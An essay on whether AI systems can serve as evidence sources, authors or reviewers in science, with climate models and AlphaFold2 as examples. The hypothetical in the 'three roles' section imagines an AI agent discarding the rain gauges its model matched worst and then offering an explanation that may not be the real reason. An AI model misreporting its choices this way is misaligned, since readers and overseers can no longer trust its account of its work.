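# AI systems in scientific debate: whether machine-supplied evidence and reviews can replace human criticism, with climate modelling as the main example

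## How scientists check one another, and where AI systems now enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in scientific debate by producing data and predictions that researchers cite as evidence, drafting papers, and writing reviews of papers. Most of these systems come from machine learning, in which engineers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program's output matches a set of examples, rather than writing out the rules it follows. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much of human experts' work such systems can take over. Climate science is a good field for examining this disagreement because it has depended on computer models for decades, nobody can yet compare its projections for the end of the century with observations, and its claims attract both hostile and friendly critics.

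### Peer review and the rest of scientific criticism

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few other specialists and decides whether to publish it after reading their comments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), reviewers screen for competent method, originality and significance, but they seldom repeat the work. Other laboratories do that in replication, under slightly different conditions, to find out how robust a result is. Peer review is only the earliest form of scientific criticism a paper meets. Later forms include replication, rival analyses, published replies, assessment reports in which panels of scientists weigh a whole literature, and model intercomparisons, in which many groups run the same experiment and publish the output for others to examine.

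The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists check one another. His *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) lists four norms to which scientists hold one another. One is organised scepticism, which requires researchers to suspend judgement on a claim and examine it by empirical and logical criteria, even where a church or a government would prefer them to leave it alone. Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He attributed the rarity of fraud to policing by fellow experts, or "the ultimate accountability of scientists to their compeers".

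Later evidence is less favourable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several frauds that went undetected for years, and work by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and collaborators on how rarely scientists attempt replications and how long contradicted results keep circulating. It also reports a 2013 review of research on peer review, which found documented bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, and poor agreement between reviewers of the same paper. Anyone comparing AI systems with human criticism should use criticism as scientists practise it, not Merton's ideal.

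### What criticism has to be like

The philosopher Helen Longino also asked under what conditions criticism improves knowledge instead of spreading one party's opinion to everyone else. She starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. For example, a study may find that a hormone and a behaviour occur together, but this is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such processes rather than merely accompany them. People usually leave such assumptions unstated and are badly placed to notice their own, but someone with a different outlook may notice them at once.

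Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, set out four conditions that a community must meet if such exchanges are to work. It needs recognised venues in which people can criticise evidence, methods and reasoning. In 1989 two chemists announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus, and other groups used journals and scientific meetings to report that they could not reproduce it. The community must also take up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response. This can be slow even when critics have a venue. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies contradicted it within a few years, but the journal that published it did not retract it until 2010.

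The next requirement is shared public standards, because a critic has to appeal to something the other side also accepts. Toxicologists who study dioxins, for example, must agree on what level of statistical significance to require and how to classify borderline tissue samples. The objection that a laboratory classified too many samples as healthy has no force without a common rule. The standards can themselves be criticized, and they also mean that a community has to answer only the objections that bear on its goals.

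Longino's remaining condition is equality of intellectual authority, which means that a consensus must not result from power or from the exclusion of dissenters. The geneticist Barbara McClintock met resistance when she proposed that some genetic elements move within chromosomes. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller argued that values common among McClintock's colleagues had made the idea look implausible in advance. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino calls this equality "tempered" because how much say people have on a matter can still depend on their training and past record.

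Longino concedes that an assumption shared by every member of a community will escape criticism even where all four conditions hold. Worse, the assumption may gain credibility it has not earned, because it has survived a process that usually works. Her remedy is openness to critics from outside the community, when any are available.

### Taking results from others

Scientists usually use one another's results without criticising them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described this with an example of two people. A has carried out a long and systematic inquiry and has evidence that a proposition is true. B has no evidence for it, but knows of A's inquiry and so has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B is epistemically dependent on A, which means that B's belief rests on evidence that A has and B has not checked. Hardwig argues that the belief is rational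 even if B could not conduct the inquiry or judge its merits, and might not understand A's evidence. He gives himself as another example, since he believes that relativity physics is correct but lacks the mathematics to read the works that support it. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

B's reasons support the view that A knows the subject, but they do not strengthen the case for the proposition itself. If B asks a second expert, C, about A, then B relies on C, who relies on A. B now depends on a longer chain, which still has to end with someone who has the evidence.

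In experimental particle physics, the same dependence exists within a single paper. One member of the team understands a part of the detector, another can perform a certain calculation, and neither can evaluate the other's contribution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Hardwig's example, the published measurement rests on evidence that no single participant fully understands. Either the group knows the result although no member does, or each member knows it vicariously, and Hardwig was comfortable with neither description. Each author can still vouch for a part of the paper, though not the whole, and this becomes important once machines do some of the work. The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla raised a related worry in 2014, that even if differences in method among many contributors cancelled out, which would help make the result reliable, this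 would not establish who can speak for the paper's integrity.

Machines add a further difficulty, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) quotes his definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. Such opacity is common and often harmless. A spectrometer may be opaque to the chemist who uses it but transparent to the engineer who designed it, and the chemist could learn how it works. Opacity is essential when the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know those elements. If the limit lies in human cognition, no human colleague can make up for it.

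Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which carry out too many steps too fast for anyone to follow. Scientists therefore used essentially opaque models before the present wave of AI, and they understand both the older and the newer models only in part. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, extends the point to image classifiers and simulations built by machine learning, many of which are black boxes even to their developers.

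Koskinen also draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Relying on something means counting on it to work. Trust, in Baier's sense, also means holding the other party answerable, so a failure can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment. If a climber's rope snaps because it was carelessly made, the climber has a grievance against the manufacturer, not the rope. Some philosophers prefer a less demanding notion of trust that extends to machines. Koskinen holds that scientific collaboration needs trust in Baier's sense, and much of the dispute over AI systems depends on whether that is right.

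### Two kinds of climate model, and reanalysis

A physics-based climate model is a program that computes the climate by approximating solutions to equations for motion, heat and moisture. Its programmers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid, with cells often around 100 kilometres across, and the program calculates temperature, wind and humidity in every cell, one short time step after another, for simulated decades. Many processes that affect the climate, such as thunderstorms, are smaller than a cell, so modellers use parametrization, in which a simpler formula estimates the combined effect of these processes from conditions in the cell as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice of parameters may depend on considerations outside mathematics and physical theory, and climate scientists have argued over such choices for as long as the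 models have existed.

An AI climate model has learned some or all of the behaviour of the atmosphere or ocean from data. In some designs, machine learning supplies only the parametrizations, while equations calculate the rest. In others, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, predicts its state some hours later, and repeats the process from its own output. Once trained, such a model usually runs much faster than a physics-based one, which is a large part of its appeal.

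The training data usually come from a reanalysis. Raw weather records are patchy, dense over Europe and thin over the southern oceans. To fill the gaps, a weather centre runs one fixed version of its forecasting model over past decades and regularly corrects it towards what stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites observed. This produces a complete, gridded history of the weather. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, provides hourly data from 1940 onwards and is the reanalysis developers use most often for training. A reanalysis combines measurements with model output, in proportions that vary by quantity. Over most of the world, ERA5's rainfall comes from the underlying model's short forecasts, not directly from rain gauges. An AI model trained on ERA5 rainfall can therefore learn the forecasting model's mistakes.

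### One rainfall claim in three roles

An AI system can serve as a source of evidence, an author, or a reviewer. To distinguish these roles, suppose a paper reports that the heaviest winter rainfall in a mountain river basin will be a fifth heavier by the 2060s, and a water authority has to decide whether to strengthen a dam. Traditionally, a climate modeller would run a physics-based model, two hydrologists would analyse the output and write the paper with her, and two outside specialists would review it.

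If the group uses an AI climate model as its source of evidence, critics are less able to question the model's inner steps. With a physics-based model, a critic could ask the modeller why the rain increases and get an answer in terms of physical processes. Perhaps warmer air carries more moisture into the basin, or perhaps the increase is an artefact of the thunderstorm formula, which the critic could replace before running the model again. A network that maps one state of the atmosphere directly to the next may have no such formula to replace, and its internal numbers don't provide a comparable explanation. The difference is one of degree, since nobody follows every step of a physics-based run either. The group can still test the output, for instance by withholding some past winters from training and comparing the model's rain with the gauges. But this tests the model only on a climate that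 has already occurred, so it can't confirm the group's claim about a future one.

Now suppose an AI system is the author. An agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of tasks, selects the climate model runs, discards two rain gauges as faulty, does the statistics and writes the text. A reader notices that the climate model had matched those two gauges worst and asks why they were excluded. A human author would have to give a reason or admit to having none, and a bad answer would lead to a correction, a retraction or lasting doubt among colleagues. The language model can also generate a reason, but it may not be the one that led to the exclusion, and the model faces no penalty if it is false. The paper no longer has an author who answers for the choices, because a researcher who signs it vouches for decisions that she did not make and may never have looked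 at. One group went further in 2025 and named the chatbot Grok 3 as lead author of a climate paper. An agent can, however, log every command it runs, which is a fuller record than most human authors keep, although somebody still has to read it.

Finally, the journal gives the manuscript to an AI reviewer, which is a language model or an agent built on one. A hydrologist who had worked in that basin might know that its gauges miss much of the wind-blown snow, so a model that closely matches them is too dry. Whether an AI reviewer would raise this point would have to be tested. The review certainly loses the judgement of an independent specialist, who has a reputation at stake and uses what she learns from the manuscript in her own later work. Longino's worry about shared assumptions is especially relevant here, because if the same language model writes and reviews the paper, or the reviewer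 is a second model trained on much the same text, an assumption built into both may pass without comment.

When AI systems fill all three roles, a claim may be published without any human specialist having examined it. The water authority, like Hardwig's B, relies on someone else to hold the evidence, but if it traces the claim back it may not find a person who does. Rival groups can still criticise the claim later, and others can publish replies, but they need the time and motive to examine it. Rainfall in later winters can also test the claim, though the decision about the dam may have to be made before then.

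### Three views

On the accountability view, scientific knowledge requires trust between agents who can answer for their claims, so a machine cannot take an expert's place. On the reliability view, good evidence that a method is reliable justifies belief in its results, even if nobody understands how it works. On the delegation view, AI systems should do much or all of the routine reviewing of papers.

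The accountability and reliability views disagree about whether Hardwig's chain must end in a person or can end in a record of success. Even if a record is enough, someone must still show that a model's success in reproducing past weather carries over to a warmer climate. A person can accept the reliability view for evidence and still reject the delegation view, which also depends on the purpose of review. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, counting the errors that human and AI reviewers find and miss would largely settle the question. If review also serves to keep researchers answerable to one another, an AI reviewer might not fulfil that purpose even if it caught more errors than a human.

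## The view that scientific trust needs people who can answer for their claims

The accountability view starts from how scientists already work together. Koskinen's argument for it has five premises:

1. Collaborative science runs on opaque epistemic dependence, in which researchers use results that they lack the expertise to check.
2. Researchers can manage this dependence only by trusting one another. Mere reliance is not enough.
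3. Only an agent who can take responsibility for its actions is a proper object of such trust.
4. An AI system is not an agent of that sort.
5. When a system is essentially opaque, no developer or user can take full responsibility for its workings either.

It follows that scientists who use an essentially opaque system depend on something they cannot trust, and that no one they could trust instead is answerable for it.

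### Why reliance is not enough

Hardwig's physicists, none of whom could vouch for the whole of their paper, illustrate the dependence in premise 1. The claim that this dependence calls for trust is more contentious. Suppose a hydrologist uses a colleague's statistical analysis that she cannot follow. She could count on him as she would on a thermometer, because he has usually been right. But his record of accurate results is weak evidence about whether he will invent data, cut corners, or publish her idea as his own, none of which a thermometer can do. It is also weak evidence about how he will make choices that the data do not settle, which philosophers call value decisions. When he estimates future floods, for example, he has to decide whether overstating the danger would be worse than understating it, and this affects where he sets his thresholds. Koskinen, following the philosopher Torsten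 Wilholt, says that collaborators must trust one another to make such decisions acceptably.

Checking a colleague's work reduces the need for trust and shifts some of it to other people, but cannot remove it entirely, because people also carry out the checks. Scientists use training, documentation and peer review as controls, and Koskinen agrees that without them their trust would be irrational. But readers who rely on peer review trust anonymous reviewers to have been honest and thorough, and those who consult the laboratory's records trust someone to have kept them truthfully.

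On Philip Nickel's less demanding account of trust, a machine can be trusted, because trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. But Koskinen asks when a responsible researcher is justified in acting on such an attitude. A researcher worried about fraud, carelessness or an unacceptable value decision needs to trust an agent who can recognise an obligation and be at fault for breaking it.

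This view remains contested. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) examines a dispute between Baron, who claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI systems given a sound inductive basis, and Fan, who holds that opacity disqualifies such systems. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Someone who holds the accountability view could accept Baron's use of the word "trust" and still deny that an inductive record serves the same purpose as colleagues who can answer for their claims.

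### Why AI differs from earlier instruments

Scientists have always used instruments they do not understand. In Koskinen's reconstruction of the usual philosophical account, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders. Similarly, a chemist trusts the designers of her spectrometer, who can answer for any value decisions built into it. On this account, depending on an instrument is another way of depending on colleagues.

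Nobody can fully fill the designer's role for an essentially opaque system. Koskinen argues that, until recently, the only opaque sources scientists depended on happened to be people who could answer for themselves, and that the accepted account of trust was built on this coincidence.

She illustrates the difficulty with a 2018 experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The patch works under different lighting and from different camera angles, and it is not entirely clear why. Testing exposed this weakness, so developers can now allow for it. Scientists would also notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss an equally serious mistake that was less absurd, because they cannot monitor the process that produced it.

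Physics-based climate models are essentially opaque too, so premise 5 seems to count against them as well. A defender of the argument could reply that people chose a physics-based model's equations and parametrizations and can defend those choices, whereas much of what corresponds to them in a network trained on data emerged during training. This difference is real, but relying on it makes responsibility depend on how much of a system somebody can account for, while Koskinen's argument treats responsibility as something a person either can or cannot take in full.

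### What Koskinen does and does not conclude

Koskinen concludes that "we currently have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science". Social epistemology is the study of how people acquire knowledge with and from one another, so she is identifying a gap in philosophy. She describes AI systems as extremely useful, and does not say that they give false results or that scientists should stop using them. She allows that someone may yet fill the gap, but thinks the arguments that trust is necessary are too strong for any promising account to disregard.

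Her worry is only about justification, where a model's output is itself the evidence for a claim. She agrees that opacity does no harm if a system suggests a hypothesis and researchers then test it without opaque tools. For example, a group might see a pattern in an AI climate model's output, ask whether winter storms are shifting towards the river basin, and check gauge records to find out.

Koskinen looks for a solution in three theories of how cognition is shared between people and instruments. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble space telescope, its computers and its staff form one system that produces knowledge, but that only the people in it are agents, because only they deserve praise or blame. This works for the telescope because someone is responsible for knowing whether each piece of equipment is working. Nobody has that role for an opaque classifier, so on Giere's theory it becomes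 what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent, which scientists depend on as they would on a colleague even though it cannot answer for anything.

Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that a person and an instrument can form a single extended agent, provided that the person could respond if something went wrong, which the user of an opaque classifier often could not do. Andy Clark drops this condition because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is also stricter than everyday life about memory, since historians do not accept recollections without question. Besides, Clark and David Chalmers count a device as part of someone's mind only if the person more or less automatically accepts its output, and researchers do not treat opaque AI systems that way.

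### Trusting the expert who relies on the machine

People outside a field seldom deal with its instruments directly. They may therefore reason as follows:

- The water authority trusts the climate modeller.
- The modeller relies on an AI climate model.
- So the authority may trust the AI climate model.

This transfer argument resembles Hardwig's chain of experts, and it raises no problem for an ordinary instrument. If the modeller had used a rain gauge, she would have relied on it because she trusted people who understand rain gauges, and the authority, in trusting her, would also have been trusting them.

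Koskinen does not dispute the authority's trust in the modeller, who may be honest, competent and careful. She also accepts that the modeller does in fact rely on the AI model, but denies that this reliance can justify the authority in trusting it. The modeller can pass on a justified attitude only if she has one herself, and on the accountability view her reliance is blind, because she cannot explain how the model works and knows nobody who can. Nor could the authority's attitude to the model be trust in the demanding sense, since the model cannot betray anyone. This did not matter with the rain gauge, because the authority's trust could rest on people.

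The paper *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* distinguishes internal trust, which experts place in information from other experts, from external trust, which nonexperts place in information from experts. In these terms, Koskinen's argument is about internal trust. The authority's external trust is vulnerable only because it assumes that the experts' dealings with one another and with their tools are sound.

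One possible repair to the transfer argument is for the modeller to support her reliance on the model with a record of tests, an approach that Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call computational reliabilism. She would then be passing on her evidence about the model, and the water authority would not need to trust the model itself. Koskinen thinks this approach describes current practice well but leaves out responsibility. The repair would help the water authority only to the extent that the tests match the climate of the 2060s.

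### No default right to believe a simulation

Some philosophers think that demands like Koskinen's rest on a mistaken assumption, because people need no special reason to believe most of what they are told. Tyler Burge calls the warrant for such beliefs an entitlement. A person may accept what someone tells her, without evidence that the speaker is reliable, unless she has reason to doubt it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, one attraction of such theories is that they allow warranted beliefs for young children and animals, who could not defend their beliefs with arguments.

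Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, gives the example of a driver who goes through a green light believing that the cross traffic will stop. The driver knows nothing about the other motorist, the other car or those particular lights, but nobody would call the belief unreasonable. The driver would no longer be entitled to it if the other car were swerving.

Alvarado names Barberousse and Vorms (2014), in *About the warrants of computer-based empirical knowledge*, among those who extend entitlement to computer simulations. On this view, scientists may accept a simulation's results when nothing counts against them, just as people trust their eyes without knowing how vision works and trust experts without examining their education. If this view were right, it would undercut Koskinen's argument, because opacity would not be a problem until something went visibly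 wrong.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, answer that scientific investigation has different norms from ordinary belief. Trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theoretical principles, and without these a simulation risks being little more than speculation. The driver at the lights must decide in a second and can't wait for proof, but a scientist usually has time to look for evidence, and others will build on what she publishes.

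Alvarado's dissertation, which Symons supervised, develops the reply in more detail. Burge's theory allows for methods that pass on content without adding anything that needs its own justification. If a simulation only passed on the content of its equations, anyone with good reason to accept the equations could accept the output too. But programmers have to transform the equations considerably to make them run, and what they add, such as a climate model's formula for thunderstorms, needs its own testing. The analogy with Burge's methods is weaker still for a network that learned the atmosphere's behaviour from data, because it has no physical equations whose content it could pass on.

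Alvarado also denies that accurate predictions are enough. Galileo's telescopes went through many sceptical tests before they became part of science. Alvarado imagines a group of people who worship an oracle and defend it by pointing to its successes, and argues that scientists need better reasons than theirs, including some understanding among practitioners of how the instrument reaches its results.

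This supports the accountability view only in part. A default right to believe does look too generous when a dam depends on the projection, and rejecting it puts the burden of proof on those who use the simulation. But they would meet that burden with evidence, engineering and theory, which are different from having people who can answer for the claims. Someone who holds the reliability view could accept the first two requirements and dispute how much theory is necessary. An AI climate model can have careful engineering and, at least for the recent past, abundant evidence. By this standard it is weakest on theory, and having answerable developers would not by itself fix that.

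### What a human critic offers

Suppose the hydrologist, now reviewing the rainfall paper, objects that the gauges miss wind-blown snow. When the authors ask how she knows, she cites measurements from two sites where shielded and unshielded gauges stood side by side, which both they and the editor can examine. If the authors show that every gauge in their study had a shield, she withdraws the objection, and she cannot fairly raise it later against another paper with shielded gauges.

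She also has something to lose. The editor knows her name and can stop sending her manuscripts if her reports are careless. If she steals the authors' method, they can complain to her university. Koskinen discusses Karen Jones's account of trust, among others. In Jones's account, trustworthy people treat others' reliance on them as a reason to do what is expected. The threat of a penalty helps when that motive is weak, especially in the parts of the work that nobody will check.

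Actual reviewing often falls short of this. Authors usually do not know who reviewed them, so a reviewer who writes a poor report risks little beyond one editor's good opinion, and few journals punish lazy reviewing. Longino's conditions concern the community because a single critic may be stubborn or biased. A language model can also revise its position under pressure, but it has no stake of its own. Its developers have reputations and can suffer penalties, so the argument depends largely on whether they can answer on its behalf.

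### Can developers answer for an opaque system?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust between responsible agents but argues that science using AI can meet this need. He notes that many systems used in science, such as linear regressions and decision trees, are transparent, and that simple models sometimes perform as well as complex ones. This narrows Koskinen's conclusion but leaves it intact for deep neural networks, her main concern.

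Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks that Koskinen's argument needs the stronger requirement, full understanding, and that this requirement is untenable.

One of his examples is a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI system. The child's parents often cannot explain why he acts as he does, yet they are commonly liable if he damages someone's property. The example shows that people can owe compensation for what they do not understand, but not that they can vouch for it. The child's forecast of next winter's rain would not become credible because his parents had agreed to pay for the consequences. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her response of May 2024, quoted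 in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024). She wrote that developers may be morally and even legally responsible for an opaque tool while being unable to take informed epistemic responsibility for it.

Peters has a better argument from the opacity of human minds. Researchers do not fully know what leads them to their own conclusions. If responsibility required that knowledge, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own work, which is absurd. Koskinen answers that researchers need not describe their mental processes, because the justification of a claim is public and independent of how anyone came to think of it. A mathematician may get an idea for a theorem in a dream, but the dream will not appear in the proof. Peters replies that opacity is then no longer the issue, and the question is whether AI-based science can offer the same kind of public justification. This reply succeeds,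 because premise 5 cannot rest on opacity alone if the opacity of human minds is harmless.

Peters also shows that developers, besides paying damages, choose the training data, attack the system to find its weaknesses, remove inputs that have little or no influence, retrain it and test it again. How well they do this is an epistemic matter, and a developer who skipped the tests could not excuse herself by saying that the network was opaque. A developer can therefore answer for the care that went into the model, even under uncertainty, but she may not be able to say why it predicts a fifth more rain in one basin. Her care may be all that a colleague needs where conditions resemble those of the tests. The missing explanation matters more for an unfamiliar climate, because it would help a critic judge whether the result should hold there.

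### Can explanation methods supply public reasons?

Peters also replies that software can provide some of the missing explanation. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites the protein plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier classifications. Peters takes these to be strong public reasons, although they don't describe everything that went on in her head.

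Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP can offer something similar for an opaque classifier. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. Either may mislead, so Peters recommends cross-checks. Researchers can compare whether several methods highlight the same features, add noise to see whether the explanation is stable, or mask the highlighted features and measure whether performance drops. If a method attributed the extra rain in the rainfall projection to warm water off the coast, the group could cool that water in the input and see whether the extra rain disappeared.

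Such tests can give good evidence of what influenced an output, but whether that is a reason to believe the output depends on what else scientists know. The neuroradiologist's plaques count as a reason because medicine has independently connected them with Alzheimer's disease. Warm coastal water would also count, because hydrologists understand how it adds moisture to the air. If the method highlighted scattered grid cells with no known connection to the basin, the group would learn that the network responds to those cells but little about whether it should. So the methods help least when a system has found something new, although that is often when scientists would most like to use it.

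They are more useful for finding faults. Peters notes that a map of influential pixels may show that a classifier relied on irrelevant parts of an image, which is good evidence that its classification is invalid. A human critic can then use that finding to challenge the authors.

Peters concedes that no single explanation method is foolproof and that current ones may have a long way to go. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that explanations produced after the event merely rationalise what a system has done. Peters accepts the term, because human explanations are often rationalisations too. But in his earlier reply he admitted one difference. A researcher who gives a reason can bring her later conduct into line with it, as the hydrologist does when she stops objecting to shielded gauges. Current explanation methods do not constrain the system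 they describe, so a developer has to intervene to make it conform to the explanation.

Developers' responsibility is also connected to the supply of reasons. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems that give reasons are often the best way to ensure that someone can properly be responsible for decisions based on their outputs. If they are right, a developer can answer for an opaque system only as well as the explanations available to her allow.

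Peters requires more than reliability for trust. Developers must make their models accurate, have the relevant experts verify and validate them, involve scientists in the design, and keep monitoring and constraining performance. Explanations of a model must also be understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful enough to what it does. Developers and scientists would decide together how faithful is enough, depending on the stakes.

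Finally, he suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so AI-based research could meet the requirement of trust to a lower degree than purely human research. Koskinen's premises as stated do not allow for this, but the comparison with physics-based models already gives the idea some support. If the accountability view allowed for degrees, the water authority could give some weight to a projection whose developers can answer for how they built and tested the model. It should give more weight to a projection if someone can also explain why the rain increases and defend that explanation against a hydrologist who doubts it.

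## The view that proven reliability is enough

On the reliability view, the water authority may believe the rainfall projection even if no one can explain it, as long as there is good evidence that the AI climate model is usually right in cases like this one.

### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. A single success does not make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

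Their computational reliabilism applies this to simulations. If a reliable simulation leads a person to believe a claim about its results, that belief is justified.

This rule does not require S to know how m works. Durán and Formanek analyse opacity as a lack of access to the steps of a computation and a lack of surveyability, which is the ability to check all the steps in a finite time. If justification required both access and surveyability, nobody could justifiably believe the output of any large climate model. Durán and Formanek therefore look for grounds for belief outside the program.

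On Goldman's original theory, even Alvarado's oracle worshippers would be justified in their beliefs if their oracle happened to be reliable, which might seem too lenient. Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman left out: researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking that their ways of checking a simulation are themselves reliable. A modeller who cites a comparison with rain gauges, for example, needs grounds for trusting that comparison. This creates a chain of justifications, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends. The chain resembles Hardwig's chain of experts, except that the person at the far end has evidence about how well a method performs instead of direct evidence about future rain.

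### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence, the first of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements, which can reveal that the equations are wrong even when the program solves them correctly. The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers run models with different structures and look for a result common to all of them. If rain in the river basin increases under every plausible thunderstorm formula, the increase is less likely to be an artefact of one formula. The other two sources are the history of a technique's successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek rate expert knowledge alone as weak, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation as stronger, but they offer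 no scale for measuring how much stronger.

A network that learned the weather from data has no physical equations to solve, so this list needs changes before it fits machine learning. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, supplies them. An algorithmic system is reliable if its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have designed, coded and maintained it in line with what he calls reliability indicators, which fall into three types:

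- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, the handling of data, tests on data unlike the training set, and the past record of the techniques used. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested its software inadequately.
- Scientific grounding is the extent to which the system builds in accepted concepts and theories, and whether people who know the subject helped to choose its data and settings.
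- Community scrutiny includes replication, debate over the outputs, and checks on whether they fit what scientists already accept.

Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for drugs against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Another scientist warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning and the limits it placed on their result, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Durán treats this community scrutiny as part of what made the system reliable. He adds that indicators of reliability come in degrees, that none guarantees it, and that better ones may replace them.

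Durán uses a face classifier to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and measured an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the network had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the classifier had no connection to any established theory of crime. He argues that transparency would not have helped either. Knowing which facial traits produced a verdict explains how the network reached it, but it is circular to justify the verdict by citing the functions that computed it.

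The example does not show that transparency is useless. Durán concedes in a note that a supporter of explanation methods could use them to argue that the network had ignored what matters scientifically. His definition and his indicators are also in tension. If the classifier had stayed 95 per cent accurate on large and varied populations, its outputs would have been true most of the time, even with no scientific grounding. Durán reasonably doubts that it would have stayed so accurate, and his doubt suggests that the purpose of the indicators is to help people judge whether a record of accuracy will last beyond the cases tested. On this reading, nobody has to examine the network's inner workings, but anything found there can count as further evidence.

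### AlphaFold2 as a counterexample

The philosopher Jakob Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, applies this view to Koskinen's argument using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that DeepMind released in 2021 to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Biologists want to know this structure because it affects what the protein does, but determining it by experiment is slow and expensive. Zakharova reports in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that the main public archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020, most of them from experiments, and that AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Yet nobody has learned a general rule of protein folding from AlphaFold.

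Scientists can test such predictions blind. Since 1994 a recurring exercise called CASP has given competing groups the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet made public. Because the structures are withheld, developers cannot fit their models to the answers. Assessors then compare the groups' predictions with the experimental results. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was nearly three.

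AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score, pLDDT, for each position in the chain. EMBL-EBI, the European bioinformatics institute, explains that the score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted local structure would agree with an experimental one. At scores above 90, the backbone and side chains are typically accurate. Above 70, the backbone is usually correct but some side chains are misplaced. Scores can differ greatly within one protein, so a biologist can use the well-predicted part and disregard the rest.

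Outside groups have tested the scores too. In a later CASP round, assemblies of several chains received different scores although their observed quality was very similar. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin then compared the scores with the observed quality of the models. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, found that some low-scoring regions are nearly right, while others, which they call "barbed wire", look nothing like a real protein. Agarwal and McShan, in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction beyond rigid globular proteins*, review potential weaknesses with proteins that do not fold into a compact, rigid shape. Berkeley Lab reports that a team led by Tom Terwilliger compared predictions with experimental evidence and concluded that biologists still need experiments.

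Koskinen argues that biologists have nobody they can trust to answer for AlphaFold2, because nobody understands everything it learned in training. Ortmann argues that scientists can still be justified in relying on it, and that such trust is therefore unnecessary. He says the justification depends on whether empirical tests have compellingly established the network's reliability for the context in question, and whether trustworthy researchers carried out those tests adequately.

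By requiring trustworthy testers, Ortmann keeps part of Koskinen's position. An assessor can leak the hidden structures or leave out embarrassing failures, and colleagues can hold her responsible if she does. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both need people who can be held responsible, but for Ortmann it is enough that they answer for the tests. AlphaFold2 is an example in his favour, because a biologist who doubts a particular structure can usually have it checked by experiment without knowing anything about the network. The case against him is strongest when a wrong prediction receives a high confidence score, because nothing then prompts anyone to check it.

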